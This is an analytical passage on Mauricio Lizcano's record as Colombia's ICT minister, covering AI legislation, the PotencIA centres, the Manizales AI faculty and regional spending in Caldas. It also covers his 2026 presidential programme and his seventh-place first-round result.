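Colombian legislators had nine AI bills in progress by late August 2024. On 27 August Congress set up a temporary commission to reconcile them, and Lizcano attended its first meeting. In MinTIC's *Colombia avanza en la regulación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), he congratulated the commission's members on starting work towards a law "founded on innovation" that would make Colombia a leader in Latin America. He also said the strategy should combine development, productivity and respect for human rights.

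A single law would spare companies and courts the overlapping rules of nine separate ones. Lizcano favored innovation, but he did not say at the meeting which uses of AI the state should ban, who should supervise the rest or what penalties companies should face.

He also pressed for a data law, drafted by his ministry, that he considered important for AI. It was meant to help Colombia become a producer of technology, so it was the closest he came to putting his Cartagena speech into legislation. By mid-August the bill had passed the first of the four debates an ordinary law needs.

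Lizcano talked about AI's risks mostly in terms of inequality. At the summit, he warned that social and technological gaps would grow if the region left decisions to developed countries. His ministry's guide for the delegates, *Guía Técnica y Metodológica para el Desarrollo de Paneles y Mesas Redondas* (2024), went further. It warned that AI could threaten fundamental rights, damage democratic values and cause political instability, and gave deepfakes as an example.

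The published accounts of Lizcano's summit speech and his remarks to the commission do not mention severe or catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people build weapons or escapes human control. He may have discussed them elsewhere. At the national meeting, Andrés Anaya, a technology executive and invited speaker, dismissed as archaic the fear that AI could annihilate humanity. He imagined people merging with AI and overcoming death, but his views are not evidence of the minister's.

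Lizcano's emphasis is defensible, since Colombia did not develop the most advanced models and his ministry could do something about poor connectivity and a shortage of skills. But a regional bloc was also one of Colombia's few ways to influence the countries and companies that did develop those models. In clause 5.14, the signatories used that influence to ask for a fairer share of the technology, but not for safety tests or limits on dangerous systems.

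The government filed its own AI bill on 7 May 2025, more than three months after Lizcano had left. Olaya again spoke for the government, describing the bill as the first in Latin America to propose ethical, democratic and sovereign regulation of AI. Her emphasis differed from Lizcano's, although "sovereign" would have fitted easily into his Cartagena speech. Lizcano had supported an AI law but had not got one passed, and the science ministry took over arguing for it in public.

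### The PotencIA centres

Lizcano had more control over spending. In August 2024 the ministry planned 75 PotencIA centres in 26 of Colombia's 32 departments, at a cost of more than 130 billion pesos. MinTIC's *Hoy nace en Manizales la primera facultad de inteligencia artificial* (2024) describes them as places where data scientists and engineers would carry out advanced research with industry. Slides from May 2024, published as Alcaldía de Cartagena's *Centros potencIA* (2024), describe more modest centres with internet access, training, entertainment and a play area for children aged 4 to 10.

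The slides are easier to believe because the budget of about 1.7 billion pesos per centre would not pay for much advanced research once the ministry had built and equipped each one. A local training centre may also be more useful in a town with poor internet. MinTIC later reported that it was putting 60 centres into operation in 26 departments, a fifth fewer than planned.

The ministry also planned two large AI centres, one in Usme, in the south of Bogotá, and one in Zipaquirá, north of the city. They would cost about 50 billion pesos and combine research with support for new technology companies. Two weeks after giving that figure, the ministry was still contracting their design. It later described the projects at the two sites as faculties of quantum science, still at the planning stage. The change suggests that the ministry announced the centres before it had fully decided what they were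 for.

### The AI faculty in Manizales

Petro launched the Faculty of Artificial Intelligence and Engineering at the University of Caldas on 13 August 2024, four days after the Cartagena summit. Lizcano presented it as the first of its kind in Latin America, saying that other universities taught AI but none had a faculty that specialised in it. He said the government would support at least two more, and that the Industrial University of Santander had asked for one.

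The faculty would be housed in El Parque, an existing university building of 8,432 square metres. The ministry put the cost of strengthening and remodelling it at 54.1 billion pesos, with work due to start in February 2025. The building would have laboratories, 13 ordinary classrooms and space for 1,228 students. Lizcano did not want to wait for it, so teaching would begin elsewhere on campus. In September 2024 the university's governing council confirmed the building agreement with MinTIC and said it would soon discuss further courses (Universidad de Caldas, 2024).

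The faculty grew more slowly than its launch implied. The government had said it would start technical, undergraduate, specialist and master's programmes at the event. According to Colombia One's *Caldas Opens Colombia’s First AI Faculty With Programs Up to a Doctorate*, the university had created six programmes, but only three had the education ministry's approval. Two were running and a third was enrolling students for the first half of 2026. The first programme had 155 students, about an eighth of the number planned for the building.

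That is a respectable start for a new degree, but far below the ministry's target of more than 5,000 people trained in two years, most of them presumably through short courses. Staffing was also a concern. Universidad de Caldas' *Preguntas y Respuestas* (2025) includes a question put to the university about how many posts in its next round of academic recruitment would go to the new faculty.

### How much went to Caldas

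Besides the faculty, Lizcano backed other AI projects in Caldas, his political base. On 5 April 2024 he announced 64 billion pesos for technology in the department, according to MinTIC's *Ministerio TIC contratará universidades caldenses para estudiar creación de microprocesadores* (2024). A fibre network would receive 20 billion and connect 30,000 to 40,000 homes in its first phase. Another 20 billion would go to a technology centre in Villamaría, next to Manizales, split equally between AI and cybersecurity. The remaining 24 billion would build six PotencIA centres, one in each subregion. He also wanted local universities to study whether Caldas could set up a microprocessor company.

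With the faculty building, the total comes to 118 billion pesos in about four months. A full comparison would need the amounts for every department, but the national plan for PotencIA centres allows a partial one. The plan has 75 centres across 26 departments, an average of just under three each, while Lizcano promised Caldas six. The Caldas centres were also more expensive, at 4 billion pesos each compared with a national average of about 1.7 billion. On these figures Caldas, with roughly 2 per cent of Colombia's population, would get 8 per cent of the centres and up to 18 per cent of the money for them. The ministry may have cut the Caldas budget between April and August, which would reduce the department's share of the money.

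Lizcano argued that AI and cybersecurity were the future of the department and the country, and that Caldas had to become "a power in technology". Governor Henry Gutiérrez called the investment one of the largest in technology that Caldas had received, and was pleased that the Villamaría centre could "finally" operate. Petro backed the plan on 9 May, when he said in Manizales that his government wanted to make the city a leader in AI and a producer of microprocessors. Lizcano had raised the microprocessor idea there a month earlier, so Petro seems to have adopted his minister's proposal.

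The case is strongest for the AI faculty, because it needs an established university and putting it in Manizales spreads advanced teaching beyond Bogotá. The fibre network would have been useful too, although Lizcano considered the Pacific coast the country's worst-connected region. The six PotencIA centres are the hardest to defend. When he announced them, he gave no reason why every subregion of Caldas should have its own, at more than twice the usual cost, while the average department would get three.

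## The 2026 presidential candidacy and its result

Lizcano seems to have begun preparing his campaign soon after he left the ministry in January 2025, since his campaign programme uses unemployment figures for February 2025 and gives only a forecast for that year's growth. He had 16 months until the vote, but he needed a party that could put him on the ballot.

### Finding a party and a running mate

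Lizcano's own movement, Gente en Movimiento, could not endorse him because the Council of State, Colombia's highest administrative court, had annulled its legal status, which La Silla Vacía describes as brief. Politicians in a movement without that status have to collect signatures or find another party to endorse them. Lizcano turned to the ASI (Alianza Social Independiente), a small party led by Berenice Bedoya. It endorsed him in January 2026, according to La FM's news index, *Noticias e información de Mauricio Lizcano, cobertura completa*.

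Lizcano's ally Wilder Escobar gave up the movement's only House seat, in Caldas, to run for the Senate with the same party. Escobar knew Bedoya and had worked with an ASI-linked senator, Jairo Castellanos, on the economic committees of Congress. He campaigned on jobs, the family and protection for people with disabilities. The ASI won two House seats in March with 0.35 per cent of the vote, but a search found neither a count of Escobar's votes nor confirmation that he reached the Senate.

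Lizcano also looked for allies among other parties. He joined the launch of a coalition called Alma and told La FM that his candidacy was "firm", though he did not rule out a primary with his new partners. In the end he registered directly in late February, before the March interparty primaries, and ran for the F.A.M.I.L.I.A. coalition.

His first running mate was Luis Carlos Reyes, a fellow former minister known in the press as "Mr Taxes". Reyes withdrew for family reasons on 16 March, after three days on the ticket. Lizcano had picked him for his willingness to denounce colleagues, as Gonzalez reported in *Lizcano Announces Pedro de la Torre as his New Vice-presidential Running Mate* (2026). By Lizcano's account, Reyes had accused the finance minister in a cabinet meeting of trading in discretionary budget allocations. The choice suited a campaign against corruption, although Lizcano himself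 faced questions over his own ministry's Asoandes contract.

Pedro de la Torre replaced Reyes on 19 March. A scientist from the Caribbean department of Atlántico, he earned his doctorate in Chile and works on drug design and gene therapies for hearing and vision loss. Lizcano presented him as proof of what Colombians could achieve through effort. De la Torre gave the ticket a good life story and a link to the coast, but probably brought few reliable votes.

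### Neither Petro nor the opposition

Lizcano criticized Petro when registering his candidacy, and later distanced himself from both the president and the opposition. "None of the three options is good for Colombia," he told La FM, presumably meaning Iván Cepeda of Petro's Pacto Histórico, the hard-right lawyer Abelardo de la Espriella, and Paloma Valencia of the Centro Democrático. He called Valencia's proposal on compulsory traffic insurance populist and an attack on the health system. Close to the vote, he warned that the economy could not withstand a Cepeda victory and that De la Espriella would be worse.

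Lizcano had worked for Petro for almost two and a half years, first in the president's office. This made him a poor fit for voters who wanted a clean break from Petro, and voters who wanted continuity could already support Cepeda.

His programme went further than his interviews. It calls for "safe and responsible" fracking and more exploration for oil, gas and minerals, whereas Petro had campaigned against fracking and stopped awarding new exploration contracts. It would also replace lengthy prior consultations with "social licences". Prior consultation is a right of indigenous and Afro-Colombian communities, so that change would very likely have led to a court challenge.

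Lizcano supported fracking, unlike Petro, but so did most of his rivals. Heinrich Böll Stiftung (2026) compared the candidates' programmes and found that only Cepeda did not support it, so voters who wanted fracking could choose a candidate with a real chance of winning.

Lizcano proposed what he called a "dual" plan for health and energy. The state would build and invest in remote or poor regions where companies had no reason to operate, and private firms would have the larger role where a market already worked. This resembles his approach to connectivity as minister. He also wanted a smaller package of guaranteed health benefits that matched the budget and the scientific evidence. In energy, he would encourage private investment, import more gas and resume studying nuclear power.

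The fiscal plan is less convincing. The programme said the deficit had grown from 5 to 7 per cent of GDP, and proposed to close that two-point gap with one point from taxes and one from spending cuts. The tax revenue would come from gambling, churches and existing exemptions, with a top income tax rate of 30 per cent. The cuts would fall mainly on contract staff and transfers. But Lizcano promised 750,000 more university places, a permanent military and police presence in at least six regions, and state help with 6.5 trillion pesos of electricity debt, much of it on the Caribbean coast. He did not cost these promises or show how they fitted with the cuts.

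The document also gives the deficit as 65 per cent of GDP in one place, probably a mistake for public debt. It cites a warning from Fedesarrollo, an economic think tank, against another tax reform during the recovery, then proposes such a reform without addressing the warning.

The security chapter has 19 proposals, including elite units against extortion and closer cooperation with the United States, the European Union and NATO. None of them mentions the 2016 peace agreement, whose ratification Lizcano had steered through the Senate.

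### AI as a tool of government

Lizcano had made artificial intelligence his main theme as minister, but he gave it a small place in his presidential programme. AI appears as a tool in the chapters on work, security, health and education, and the programme has no chapter on AI itself, telecoms or connectivity.

According to the programme's passage on work, about 33.8 per cent of Colombian workers are highly exposed to AI, meaning it could complement or replace tasks in their jobs, but employers explicitly ask for AI skills in only 2.5 per cent of vacancies. Highly exposed workers earn 21.8 per cent more on average. The programme cites no source for these figures, and a search did not find one.

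Lizcano concluded that employers value AI skills, even above some traditional credentials. The figures do not support this, because exposure describes the tasks in a job, not what the worker knows about AI. An accountant may be highly exposed without ever having used AI. According to the programme itself, informal and less educated workers are less exposed, so the pay gap may largely reflect education and formal employment. Showing what AI skills are worth would require comparing similar workers with and without them.

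The policy that follows also lacks detail. Lizcano wanted to "strengthen the adoption" of AI in the labour market, but he did not say which workers the state would train or who would pay. Elsewhere he proposed that universities offer more places in AI, which continued what he had started with the faculty in Manizales.

His other proposals are easier to picture:

- **Crime.** The state would analyse large sets of crime data to predict patterns of extortion and homicide, and monitor social networks and the dark web, before sending in police or troops.
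- **Health spending.** AI would look for unusual spending and fraud once the government had unified the health system's records.
- **Medicines.** It would forecast demand and improve distribution to prevent shortages.
- **Clinical guidelines.** Digital assistants would help doctors find the recommended treatment quickly.

Forecasting demand for medicines is probably the best of these. Lizcano paired it with a single system to track each medicine from production or import to delivery, which would supply the data a forecast needs. A bad forecast would still cause shortages, but officials could compare it with actual demand and correct it. The fraud proposal is further from workable because, according to the programme, nobody has clear and reliable data on health spending.

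Predicting extortion is harder. Victims reported 12,334 cases in 2024, and according to the programme, many others stayed silent out of fear. The predictions of a model trained on those reports would partly reflect where people dare to go to the police, and could direct officers away from places where gangs have scared victims out of reporting. Homicide figures are likely to be more complete, so the case for predicting homicides is stronger. Lizcano also proposed secure reporting lines and witness protection, which might improve the extortion data over time.

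His programme sets no limits on these systems. It includes no AI regulator, no rules for automated decisions and no safeguards for people whose messages or health records the state would analyse. The security chapter's only reference to human rights concerns the eradication of illicit crops. The programme also omits the AI law he had supported as minister and the regional bloc he had called for at the Cartagena summit. It drops most of his argument that Latin America should produce technology, since nearly all the AI in it is for the state to use.

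Two links in the health chapter of the campaign programme, about Estonia and Singapore, carry a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses. Somebody on the campaign presumably found these examples with the chatbot, though this does not mean that it wrote the text. According to the programme, Singapore uses AI to monitor health resources, but the address of the linked page refers to a tool to help health workers, which may not be the same thing.

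AI did not feature much in campaign coverage either. La FM's headlines about Lizcano cover his alliances, his running mates, Petro, the economy and his rivals, but none mentions AI. This evidence is limited because he also spoke at events where AI could have come up. He was one of the candidates at a forum on Colombia's capital cities, which eight campaigns attended (Asocapitales, 2026). On the available record, the programme is his main statement on AI since leaving office.

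### Seventh place

Lizcano stayed in the race to the end. Two other candidates, Luis Gilberto Murillo and Carlos Caicedo, withdrew to support Cepeda, according to Sur's *Primera vuelta presidencial en la Región Administrativa y de planificación*. In the final week, Lizcano took part in a regional broadcaster's debate for the coffee region, according to Telecafé's *#ElEjeElige2026* (2026). The European Union observers' *Declaración Preliminar* (MOE UE, 2026) reports 11 active candidacies on polling day, although 13 names remained on the ballot.

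Lizcano came seventh on 31 May with 53,839 votes, or 0.23 per cent. The figures come from the preliminary count in *Análisis técnicos de los resultados electorales correspondientes a la primera vuelta* (2026), by the Colombian observer group Misión de Observación Electoral.

| Option | Votes | Share | Polling tables with no votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abelardo de la Espriella | 10,361,499 | 43.75% | 0.56% |
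| Iván Cepeda | 9,688,361 | 40.90% | 0.13% |
| Paloma Valencia | 1,639,685 | 6.92% | 4.86% |
| Sergio Fajardo | 1,009,073 | 4.26% | 11.00% |
| Blank vote | 406,970 | 1.72% | 12.20% |
| Claudia López | 225,517 | 0.95% | 41.40% |
| Santiago Botero | 206,140 | 0.87% | 34.81% |
| Mauricio Lizcano | 53,839 | 0.23% | 73.51% |
| Roy Barreras | 14,108 | 0.06% | 90.00% |

The blank vote, which Colombians can mark to reject every candidate, was more than seven times Lizcano's total. Zol FM reported 404,316 blank votes with 99 per cent of polling tables counted. Losing to it was embarrassing but not unusual, because it also beat López, a former mayor of Bogotá, and every other candidate who finished below Fajardo.

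Lizcano received no votes at nearly three quarters of the country's 122,020 polling tables. Much of this reflects how few votes he had, since about 64 per cent of tables would still have had none if his votes had fallen at random across the country. The observers interpret such figures as a sign that a minor candidate's support is highly concentrated in certain areas, which is only partly right in his case.

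The observers' analysis does not break the vote down by department, and no figure for Caldas turned up elsewhere. His national total is discouraging for a politician with a local base. It is only about two and a half times his personal vote in Caldas in 2006, and well below what his party's list received there that year.

A local network may not have helped much in this election anyway. Sur reports that the traditional parties promised to work for Valencia in the four departments of the coffee region, but their voters moved to De la Espriella. Nationally, the two leading candidates took almost 85 per cent of the vote. Barreras, another politician from the centre who had helped build Petro's coalition, did much worse than Lizcano. The two men's results suggest little demand for a former ally of the president who offered a middle way.

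### Since the first round

On 3 June Lizcano announced that he would back neither De la Espriella nor Cepeda in the runoff. He said that neither represented his vision of the country and that Colombia was "on the verge of a political civil war", as Portocarrero Delgado reported in *Mauricio Lizcano no apoyará a ningún candidato en segunda vuelta* (2026). Asked about Donald Trump's endorsement of De la Espriella, he instead criticised President Petro, saying he was "a victim of his own invention" because he had gone to the United States and urged soldiers there to rebel against Trump.

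López also left her voters free to choose, as did Valencia's running mate, Juan Daniel Oviedo, according to Publimetro Colombia's *No hubo acuerdos* (2026). Valencia herself supported De la Espriella, who won on 21 June by about 252,000 votes. That margin was nearly five times Lizcano's first-round total, so his voters alone could not have changed the outcome, even if they had all followed an endorsement from him.

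At the same press conference, Lizcano promised a citizens' platform and an oversight body that would check whether the next president kept his campaign promises. He ruled out seeking public office for the time being but said people would keep hearing from him for a good while.

Lizcano was back in the news on 1 August over his time at DAPRE. The magazine Semana had published recordings that it attributed to Eva Ferrer, a former presidential adviser. They mention Lizcano and contain allegations about the misuse of public money around Petro's presidency. *Esos temas nunca me los contaron* (Lozano-Luna, 2026) covers an interview in which he denied knowing of any irregularities and said prosecutors should establish whether the recordings were true. He also said he had spoken to the first lady, Verónica Alcocer, only two or three times, about technical matters such as the upkeep of the presidential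 residences.

By early December 2026 no later public activity by Lizcano had come to light, and neither had any work by the promised oversight body.
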